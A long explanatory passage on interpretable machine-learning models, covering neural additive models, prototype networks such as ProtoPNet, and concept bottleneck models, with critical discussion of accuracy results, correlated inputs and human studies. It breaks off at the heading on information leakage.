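Suppose two drugs balance each other, and a complication occurs exactly when a patient takes one without the other. Half the patients take drug A and, independently, half take drug B. Half of those who take A have the complication, as do half of those who don't, so the best curve for A is flat. The same is true for B. The additive model therefore gives everyone a risk of 50% and has an AUC of 0.5, even though the two inputs together determine the outcome.

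A reader of these flat curves would wrongly conclude that neither drug matters, even though the curves are perfectly faithful to the model's computation. The poor AUC would be a warning here, but the mistake might go unnoticed in a model with many other useful inputs.

A pair term for A and B solves the problem if the method considers that pair. GAMI-Net would not, because it reduces the search by considering only pairs in which at least one input has kept its own curve, and here it would prune both curves. Yang and colleagues cite evidence from many published experiments that interactions usually involve inputs with individual effects, and they found that the rule made no significant difference to accuracy on an artificial test function. However, all the interacting inputs in that function also had individual effects, so the test did not cover interactions between inputs that have none.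 NODE-GAM has no such rule. Neither method could model an outcome that depends only on a combination of three inputs, because both stop at pairs.

### Correlated inputs

If the pneumonia records listed each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the fever's contribution of +0.5 could come entirely from the Celsius curve, or it could be the sum of +2.0 from the Celsius curve and −1.5 from the Fahrenheit curve. Either pair of curves would give every patient the same prediction, but the second would appear to show that a high Fahrenheit temperature protects against death.

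Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, study the general form of this problem, called concurvity. It occurs when some set of curves, not all zero, cancels out over the whole dataset:

$$c_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) = 0$$

Adding these curves to a trained model changes its explanations but not its predictions. This can happen even when the inputs have no linear correlation. In one experiment, the first input was a random number $Z$, and the second input and the outcome were both its absolute value $|Z|$. The two inputs were linearly uncorrelated, but the network learned curves whose outputs had a correlation of 0.92.

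Siems and colleagues trained 60 neural additive models to predict house prices in California districts, changing only the random starting weights. The importance of correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude, varied a lot between networks. The curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out. The curve for median income, which is mostly uncorrelated with the other inputs, was stable.

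As a remedy, Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between the outputs of every pair of curves. With the penalty, population and households both contributed little, and importance varied less between networks. The average error rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, which they consider modest. This increase is nearly as large as the 0.07 gap that Agarwal and colleagues found on the same data between their additive model and an unrestricted network.

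The penalty also doesn't reliably identify which of two correlated inputs matters, so the simpler model it produces is partly the result of an arbitrary choice. In a test with two identical inputs, the network ended up using one or the other arbitrarily. When the correlation was 0.9, it used the truly predictive input more often, but not always.

Some applied work does not account for this. *Deep learning-based physiological risk stratification in night-shift hospital workers* uses a neural additive model to separate metabolic risk from the effect of age, because the night-shift workers were younger than the day workers. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that each input has an independent function. These functions have separate weights, but training fits only their sum, so if age and a metabolic measure rise together, the split between their curves may be partly accidental. The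 study used one fixed random seed for all its deep learning models, so its results cannot show whether a different seed would have changed the curves.

Correlation between inputs also makes it less reliable to correct a model by editing its curves. Agarwal and colleagues trained a model on the Broward County records that ProPublica used, and its race curve raised the predicted risk for Black defendants. They suggest keeping race as an input during training, so that its curve captures the bias, and then setting that curve to zero. This removes the whole effect only if none of it is in other curves, such as the one for prior offences. But they trained this model with feature dropout, which they say encourages a network to spread contributions across correlated inputs.

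### Curves and causes

The asthma curve would be misleading even if asthma were unrelated to every other input. It correctly describes how often asthmatics died under the care they received, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what would happen without that care. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a lecture that the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

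Agarwal and colleagues found similar patterns in the intensive care data. Patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying, and doctors thought this was probably correct. AIDS is relatively treatable, and a patient admitted for it probably doesn't have one of the more dangerous conditions that bring people to intensive care. Risk also fell at very high levels of bilirubin, a breakdown product of red blood cells, probably because doctors give those patients dialysis and other intensive treatment. Readers are unlikely to conclude that raising bilirubin helps, but they could more easily mistake a curve for a drug or for blood pressure for treatment advice.

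Agarwal and colleagues say that their curves do not show what an intervention would do. Yet the same paper uses an additive network to estimate how much individual Covid-19 patients would benefit from several treatments, based on data from about 3,000 patients. The curves suggest that anticoagulants help less as a marker of inflammation rises. If doctors gave anticoagulants to different kinds of patients at different levels of inflammation, that pattern could come from their choices rather than the drug's effect, and the additive form does not rule this out. The same problem affects the newer *DeepGAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses an additive network to show the positive and negative "impacts" of personal medical data on a diagnosis of depression. Its data come from a single point in time, so a curve could equally reflect an effect of depression on the input.

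Redrawing a curve doesn't make it causal. The pneumonia data contain few asthmatics who went without intensive care, so a doctor who corrects the asthma curve has to decide how high it should be without being able to estimate this from the data.

### Accuracy in 2020 and since

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues compared their networks with simpler and more complex models on four datasets. Higher values are better in the first two columns and lower values are better in the last two.

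| Model | Intensive care deaths (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (error) | Credit scores (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Neural additive model | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Additive model with boosted trees | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |
| Unrestricted boosted trees | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |

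The paper calls its AUC the area under a precision-recall curve, a different measure, but the values are close to the AUCs that Chang and colleagues report for datasets of the same names. Allowing curves instead of straight lines improved on regression on every dataset, though only slightly for card fraud. The additive network roughly matched the unrestricted one on the two medical and fraud tasks, but did clearly worse on house prices, where location depends on latitude and longitude together. Four datasets are too few to settle how much additivity reduces accuracy in general.

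The neural version was also no more accurate overall than the additive model with boosted trees. Its main advantage is that researchers can combine it with other neural components and train all the parts together. For example, Agarwal and colleagues gave the Broward County model separate outputs for men and women, which in effect lets every input interact with sex. The AUC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739, but the curve for race differed between men and women.

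Newer medical models use this flexibility. Ketenci, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) report in *ADHAM* that their additive network for survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death, predicts about as well as the best existing survival models. *Beyond Black Boxes* uses an additive network to detect heart attacks from routine blood tests, with one small network per measurement. It separates patients from healthy people, which is easier than the task in an emergency department, where most of the people tested have symptoms. A good score on the easier task would therefore be little indication of how much accuracy is lost by using an additive network.

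*Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* uses the largest of these medical datasets to predict death within a year of a transplant. The data cover 81,327 patients from the American registry, 3,061 from Eurotransplant, 1,546 from Scandiatransplant, and an external group of 14, which is far too few to measure an AUC precisely. The model adds one curve per input, and the inputs include the donor's age, the recipient's age and the time the heart spent without blood supply. It cannot represent a poor match between donor and recipient, for instance in body size, unless someone calculates the mismatch beforehand and enters it as a separate input.

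## Prototype networks that classify by comparison with examples

An additive network explains its predictions with a curve for each input, so each input must mean something on its own, as a patient's age does. Curves for individual pixels would explain nothing, because the brightness of a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Prototype networks for images instead compare parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are stored parts of training pictures, and add up the similarity scores. The explanation takes the form "this part looks like that part of a known woodpecker".

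Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They tested it mainly on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species that most later work also uses. Alina Barnett, a member of the team, later led the work to adapt ProtoPNet to mammograms and to EEG recordings of brain activity.

### From image patches to a score

The backbone turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of numbers, between 128 and 512 of them, that describes one patch of the photograph. A prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and it handles each of them in the same way:

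1. It computes the squared distance $d$ between the prototype and every cell, by subtracting the two lists, squaring the differences and adding them up.
2. It converts each distance into a similarity, $s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the similarity finite when $d$ is zero.
3. It keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities, so the part can be anywhere in the photograph.
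4. It multiplies that similarity by a weight for each species and adds the result to the species' total.

The species with the highest total is the prediction.

With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, a distance of 0.25 gives $\log(1.25/0.2501) \approx 1.61$, and a distance of 4 gives $\log(5/4.0001) \approx 0.22$. A perfect match gives 9.21. The similarity rises steeply when a patch is very close to the prototype, and distant patches add almost nothing to the score. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing. With the same $\epsilon$, the distances are about 0.0014 and 0.012. If both weights are 1, the two parts add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's total.

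### How training produces the prototypes

Training begins by adjusting the backbone and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong predictions, the loss contains a clustering cost and a separation cost:

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \,\in\, \text{own}} \; \min_{z} \|z - p\|^2 \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_{p \,\in\, \text{other}} \; \min_{z} \|z - p\|^2$$

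Here $z$ runs over the patches of training image $i$, and $p$ runs over the prototypes of the image's own species or of all other species. The clustering cost is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation cost is low when no patch is close to a prototype of another species. Chen and colleagues also fix the final weights during this stage, at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. A patch that resembles another species' prototype therefore lowers the score of the image's own species, which favours prototypes that are distinctive of one species.

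At this point a prototype is a list of numbers with no picture attached. The next step, projection, replaces it with the list for the nearest patch in any training image of the same species. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only slightly, it cannot change a correct prediction that had a large enough lead over the other species. Moving prototypes further can reduce accuracy, so some later designs skip projection. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues argue in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) that those designs are not inherently interpretable. Without projection, the nearest real patch can be arbitrarily far from the prototype, so a picture of that patch may have little to do with what the network compares.

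Finally, training adjusts the weights of the last layer and pushes the negative ones towards zero. This discourages reasoning by elimination, in which a bird gets points for one species because it does not resemble another.

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and were trained on the same images, cropped to the bird.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
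|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was better with the two oldest backbones and worse with the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. On photographs of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points.

Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time. The combined network has the same form as a single one, but with up to 30 prototypes per species to read. Combining networks usually helps black boxes too, so the fair comparison would be with three ordinary networks combined. On uncropped photographs, individual ProtoPNets reached only 73% to 76%, and a combination of three reached 80.8%.

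### Shared prototypes and movable parts

A single prototype can respond to different things in different photographs, perhaps a wing in one and a branch in another. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *PIP-Net*. According to *Birds look like cars* (2025), PIP-Net begins with contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to give matching descriptions to altered copies of the same image. This is meant to make each prototype stand for one visual pattern before the network learns which patterns go with which class.

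PIP-Net's prototypes do not belong to particular classes. At each location in the image they compete, because the network scales their responses to add up to one. The score for class $c$ is then

$$\ell_c = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, s_k, \qquad w_{c,k} \ge 0$$

where $s_k$ is the strongest response of prototype $k$ anywhere in the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies PIP-Net to chest X-rays, uses 768 prototypes. Because no weight is negative, a prototype can only add evidence for a class. An image that contains no familiar part gets a low score for every class, and PIP-Net can then abstain, a feature that AIX Group highlights in its summary of the method.

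ProtoPNet shows each prototype as a rectangle, which may contain a head, a bit of wing and some sky, so the reader has to guess which of them matters. ProtoViT, a network by Ma and colleagues, divides a prototype into several small parts that can move relative to one another. It first pairs the prototype part and image patch that match best, then looks for the next pair among neighbouring patches, and so on. Training can also drop parts that don't help, so the network adjusts the scores to avoid putting smaller prototypes at a disadvantage. For example, if a prototype keeps three of its four parts, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the network multiplies their sum by 4/3 to get 3.2. Ma and colleagues report that ProtoViT is generally more accurate than earlier prototype networks.

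A remaining problem is that the prototypes in such networks usually repeat the same concepts, according to *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025). Ten prototypes for a species may then only show several views of the same head.

### Removing a bad prototype

A user who finds a prototype that shows only background will want to remove it. Setting its weights to zero is easy but can reduce accuracy, and retraining the whole network is slow and may bring the problem back. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) instead compute a large set of models in advance, all nearly as good as the best one (a Rashomon set), and let the user choose among them.

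They make this feasible by keeping the backbone and prototypes fixed, so that only the final weights $w$ vary. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss $\ell$ is shaped roughly like a bowl, and the weights whose loss stays below a limit $\theta$ fill an ellipsoid:

$$(w - w^*)^T H (w - w^*) \le 2\,(\theta - \ell(w^*))$$

where $H$ describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction. Deleting a prototype means requiring its weight to be zero, which cuts a flat slice through the ellipsoid. Every point in the slice is an acceptable model without that prototype. If the slice misses the ellipsoid, no such model exists, and the program warns the user. The remaining weights can change a lot. In one example, deleting a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, rather different one.

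To test this with people, Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet on them. They then asked 31 people recruited online to delete every prototype that showed only a square. On average, participants deleted about 81 prototypes in 34 minutes, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Computation took 2.1 of those minutes, compared with 93.7 minutes for an earlier method that retrains the network. Retraining only the last layer, a simpler alternative, took 8.4 minutes and lost about as much accuracy, but it did not guarantee that the deleted prototypes stayed out. The backbone had still learned from photographs with squares, so the remaining prototypes could carry traces of the squares that no participant would notice.

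Donnelly and colleagues also tried the method on skin cancer images. Ten of the network's 21 prototypes did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. The researchers deleted nine of them, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned them not to delete the tenth, and accuracy fell to 57.9% when they did. They present this as a success because the warning was correct, but it is also worrying because the network's accuracy depended heavily on a prototype that seemed unrelated to the lesion. Choosing other final weights could not fix this dependence, although the method can add new candidate prototypes from the training images.

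### Noise and compression

Every design so far relies on distances or similarities between lists of numbers produced by a backbone, but a person sees only the pictures. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the explanations make sense only if patches that are close in the network's representation also look alike to people, and patches that look alike to people are also close in the representation. They found that ProtoPNet can fail to meet either condition.

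In their "Head on Stomach" experiment, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and changed the pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, so that a prototype would match an unrelated place. In one case, a stored head that had matched the bird's head matched its stomach after the change, with an even higher score. The predicted species stayed the same. They tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and counted a success if at least one prototype's match moved. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately disturbed images lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points.

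Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in general are vulnerable to noise designed to fool them, and ordinary photographs do not contain such noise. Their other experiment is more relevant to practice. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test photographs with the same compression pattern but only 45% to 50% on the original test photographs, although the two versions look almost identical to people. The networks had evidently learned to recognise species by traces of compression. Yet their explanations still consisted of matching pictures of bird parts, with no sign that compression mattered.

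This is the same kind of shortcut as the word "portable" on X-rays, but compression, unlike a word, is invisible in a prototype. Hoffmann and colleagues found a simple remedy in this case, which was to compress a random half of the training images, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original photographs was then 76% to 78%, within two points of their normal ProtoPNets, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely. But researchers have to suspect compression before they can apply this remedy, and they can't see any reason to suspect it in the prototypes.

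Hoffmann and colleagues call their paper a plea for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are often useful. I think their results leave the last layer of ProtoPNet unchallenged, since the similarities do add up to the score. The results undermine the inference that two patches share the feature you notice if their lists of numbers are close.

### The highlighted region

ProtoPNet also marks where in the photograph it found each match. It enlarges the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. This assumes that each cell describes only the patch at its own position. But each layer of a deep backbone combines neighbouring cells, so a cell in the final grid can depend on most or all of the photograph. A rectangle around a bird's head may mark a similarity that depends partly on the water behind it. Attention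 weights on words have the same weakness when a recurrent network has already combined information from different words.

The agreement condition can be tested by changing the pixels outside the rectangle. If the rectangle is right, the similarity should stay the same. ProtoPNet's design doesn't guarantee this. A designer can guarantee it by using a backbone whose cells depend only on small areas, but this gives the network less context.

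ProtoViT's design, by contrast, makes every comparison depend on the whole image, however small the highlighted patch is. Its backbone is a vision transformer, which uses attention to exchange information between all patches. Before comparing a patch with a prototype, ProtoViT also subtracts a list of numbers that summarises the whole image. Ma and colleagues do this to get more focused matches, and accuracy drops substantially without it.

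### Can people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

The largest test with people is *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 950 participants online, 50 for each of 19 studies. Most knew little about machine learning. The bird studies compared explanations from GradCAM, a post-hoc method that produces a heat map of important regions; BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions; ProtoPNet; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

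In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species' names to make people rely on the explanations. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly.

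| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference (points) | Correct choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, a poor result for a method meant to expose errors. The gap between how often they believed right and wrong predictions was largest for ProtoPNet, but with 50 people per study, its lead over BagNet means little. When participants had to choose among four options, they did better with GradCAM's heat maps than with prototypes. But when the model GradCAM was explaining had misclassified the photograph, their success rate fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing. Kim and colleagues did not run this harder test for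 ProtoPNet, so its 54.5% success rate covers only photographs the network classified correctly.

They also asked participants to rate how similar each matched pair of patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values imply that each ProtoPNet correlation was based on only about ten data points. These correlations do not support the claim that ProtoPNet's similarity scores match human judgments, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

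A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, similarity scores and weights. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues left out most of the technical detail and mainly showed participants the matched patches. This may have put ProtoPNet at a disadvantage, because weak and strong matches look equally important without their scores. But even with simplified explanations, the study took participants nearly 14 minutes on average, twice as long as the GradCAM study, so lay readers may be unable to use the full explanation.

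Participants still valued explanations. On average, they said they would switch to a model without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk uses.

Newer studies mostly test different things. The 31 participants in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment looked for coloured squares, which are much easier to recognise than a misidentified bird. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, judged whether a PIP-Net prototype mixed several concepts, chose how to split it, and then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent. In *ProDG* (2026), which generates prototype images to explain existing networks post hoc, participants rated the similarity between prototypes and photographs from 1 to 5. They also chose which of several explanations better matched an image, which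 is closer to the task in *HIVE*. A prototype can look consistent and still support a wrong prediction, so ratings of appearance don't show whether people catch errors.

### Prototypes in medical tables

Prototypes for tabular data can be written in words and numbers, which makes a resemblance much easier to check. *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) adapts ProtoPNet to patient records in a network called MEDIC. MEDIC divides each laboratory value into three ranges, whose limits it learns during training. Learned masks then select small groups of inputs, such as bilirubin and liver size. A small network turns each group into a list of numbers, and MEDIC compares these lists with prototypes taken from real patients. As in ProtoPNet, only the best match for each prototype counts towards the prediction.

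Some of the learned limits are close to standard medical ones. For albumin, a blood protein, MEDIC set the lower limit at 3.7 grams per decilitre, compared with the standard reference value of 3.5. For copper, it set the top of the lowest range at −8.98, a level no patient can have, so it effectively uses two ranges.

Karolczak and Stefanowski measured performance by the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of cases detected) and specificity (the share of non-cases correctly identified).

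| Model | Cirrhosis (312 patients) | Kidney disease (158) | Diabetes (768) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.656 | 0.989 | 0.733 |
| Boosted trees | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.745 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.738 |
| MEDIC | 0.689 | 1.000 | 0.737 |

MEDIC performed about as well as the black-box models, but the datasets are small and the differences between models are tiny. One of the three outcome groups in the cirrhosis data has only 19 patients. A single decision tree, which is already readable, did almost as well on kidney disease and diabetes.

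Karolczak and Stefanowski also show how MEDIC classified one cirrhosis patient, for whom it predicted death. The second-best match among its prototypes had a similarity of 0.846:

| Condition in the prototype | The patient |
|---|---|
| No enlarged liver | Enlarged liver |
| No spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin | None |
| Cholesterol of at least 667 | 370 |
| Copper of at least 103.76 | 42 |

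The patient fails three of the four conditions. All five best-matching prototypes require a liver of normal size, which this patient does not have, yet Karolczak and Stefanowski list the absence of an enlarged liver among the signals that contributed to the prediction. The conditions are readable, but MEDIC compares the lists that its small network produces, and those can be similar even when the conditions don't match. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same gap with birds, but here a doctor could spot it by comparing two columns.

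The written prototypes also reveal a problem with the data. Several use the number of days since the patient registered. In this dataset the count stops when a patient dies, so a low number can result from the outcome that MEDIC is supposed to predict.

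## Concept bottlenecks and information leakage

MEDIC describes its prototypes in words, but it compares lists of numbers that may not match those words. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts a value for each of a set of concepts, which are human-named properties such as "bone spur", and then computes its output from those values alone. A doctor who thinks a value is wrong can replace it and see how the output changes.

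By 2009, some networks recognised faces and animals through named attributes, but ordinary deep networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern backbones and gave it its current name. Some language models now have concept bottlenecks too, and some mammography networks predict a lesion's margin before estimating whether it is malignant.

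### From image to concepts to prediction

The model has two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

Here $g$ is a backbone that turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values $\hat{c}$, and $f$ computes the prediction $\hat{y}$ using only those values. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match its concept's label. Training therefore requires images labeled with every concept and the outcome, but the trained network needs only the image.

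They tested the design on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which collects data on patients at risk of the disease. The network predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a measure of severity with four levels in this version. Radiologists use its ten concepts, such as narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and calcification, to assign the grade. The other task used the 200 bird species on which Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, as its concepts.

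Each knee X-ray has its own concept labels, but all birds of a species share the same ones. The original bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged, even if its wings were hidden. A network can learn to predict these labels by identifying the species, without detecting wing colour. The bird task is therefore a weak test of whether a network detects the labelled concepts in an image.

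### Three ways to train a bottleneck

In *independent* training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and $g$ learns separately to predict them. The two parts meet only when the network is in use. In *sequential* training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from its predictions, so $f$ can adapt to the mistakes that $g$ tends to make. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

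where $L_Y$ measures the error in the final prediction, $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. With $\lambda$ near zero, the network is an ordinary black box. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for knees and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them.

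The table gives the errors that Koh and colleagues found on images held back from training. The knee columns show root mean square errors, and the bird columns show the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Knee grade | Bird species | Knee concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
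| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |
| Black box that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On knees, the sequential and joint bottlenecks were more accurate than the ordinary black box, but they were trained with concept labels and the black box was not. To correct for this, the black box in the last row was trained to predict the concepts alongside its main output. Compared with this black box, the bottleneck's lead on knees nearly disappears, and its deficit on birds grows from 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. This stronger black box does not allow interventions, because changing one of its predicted concepts does not change its main output.

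Koh and colleagues measured the ordinary black box's concept errors by fitting linear models to its internal features after training. The bottlenecks predicted concepts much better than these linear models did, but their error rate of 3.4% over 112 attributes still means almost four wrong attributes per photograph on average.

The joint bottleneck had a species error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent one, although its concept error was only slightly lower. Koh and colleagues explain that joint training lets the network modify its concepts to improve the final prediction, but the error rates do not show how the concepts changed.

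### Correcting one concept

For birds, $f$ is a single linear layer, so a reader can look up the weight of each attribute. For knees it is a small network with three layers, which is harder to read. A simplified version with two concepts and a weighted sum shows how an intervention works:

$$\text{grade} = 0.2 + 0.7 \times \text{narrowing} + 0.5 \times \text{spurs}$$

Suppose the network predicts a narrowing of 1 and a spur value of 2. The grade is 0.2 + 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.9, which rounds to 2. A radiologist sees that the spur is an image artefact and sets its value to 0. The network recomputes the grade as 0.9, which rounds to 1. The drop of 1.0 equals the spur value times its weight, so this last step meets the agreement condition of Madsen and colleagues.

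An intervention changes a value in the network and leaves the patient's knee as it was. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the network's swelling value can make the predicted grade more accurate, but reducing the actual swelling would not improve the arthritis.

When Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing wrong concept values with the dataset's labels, accuracy rose well above that of the black box. This result is stronger evidence for the knee task than for the bird task, because the 112 bird attributes together determine the species, as Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Supplying all the correct attributes therefore amounts to supplying the species.

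### When concept labels are missing

Concept labels can be expensive. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses chest X-rays with 13 concepts. A layperson can recognise a fracture or a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart requires a nurse or physician, and some of the other concepts require a radiologist. People with the same expertise would be needed later to correct the network's concept values.

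A post-hoc concept bottleneck can avoid these costs by keeping a trained backbone fixed and adding a layer that converts its features into concept values, followed by a new final layer. The added layers take part in the computation, so this is not a post-hoc explanation, despite the name. The concept layer can learn from a separate collection of labelled images, such as pictures of striped objects for the concept "striped". Label-free bottlenecks instead use a language model to list concepts that might be useful. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a phrase, then labels the images.

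A language model that has not seen the images may list concepts that nobody could see in them. For photographs of skin lesions, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found suggestions such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report". Their own method, which researchers from the Politecnico di Milano and MIT published in March 2026, takes its concepts from what a trained black box has already learned:

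1. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite the backbone's features as a list of numbers that are mostly zero, produces candidate concepts. Ideally each number in the list responds to one visual property.
2. The multimodal language model GPT-4.1 names each candidate after seeing ten images that activate it strongly and ten that don't activate it.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing or not showing it.
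4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features, and a linear layer with few non-zero weights turns the predictions into a class.

The third step is there because a name is only a guess about what a candidate responds to. De Santis and colleagues therefore train the network to detect the named property instead of using the candidate's own activity as the concept value. Their reported costs add up to $0.16 per concept, or about $420 for the 2,648 concepts for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

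To compare methods fairly, they adjusted every network until five concepts, on average, accounted for 95% of the total contribution to a class score.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the network's own features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Concepts labelled by an object detector | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

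The bottleneck that used concepts from the network's own features was the most accurate of the bottlenecks on all three datasets, but it was still 3 to 7 points less accurate than the black box. Its errors can be easy to trace. In one case it mistook a lesion for a basal cell carcinoma because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero produced the correct diagnosis. It is harder to explain why it detected nests that weren't there because, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, the step from image to concept remains a black box.

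### When the concepts are not enough

Other designs deal with concept lists that lack something the task requires. A hybrid bottleneck adds unnamed values, learned without concept labels, and passes them to the final layer along with the named concepts. The unnamed values form a side channel through which information can travel from image to output without passing through a named concept. Some post-hoc bottlenecks have a similar channel, which makes a separate prediction from the backbone's features and adds it to the concept-based prediction.

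Concept embedding models add capacity within the concepts themselves by representing each one as a vector. The vector for "black wings" can therefore encode other details of the wings, or of anything else in the photograph, as well as whether the wings are black. An intervention replaces the vector for "absent" with the vector for "present", or the reverse.

Marcou and colleagues address a problem with ordinary side channels. If a user corrects a concept, the unnamed values stay as they were and may still reflect the original mistake. Their network learns how named and unnamed values vary together and updates the unnamed ones after each correction. With one concept $c$ and one unnamed value $r$, the expected value of $r$ changes by

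$$\Delta r = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, c)}{\text{Var}(c)} \, \Delta c$$

If the covariance between a concept's score and an unnamed value is half the score's variance, raising the score by 2 raises the expected unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that this adjustment improves accuracy over competing methods when the concept list is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective.

### What leakage is

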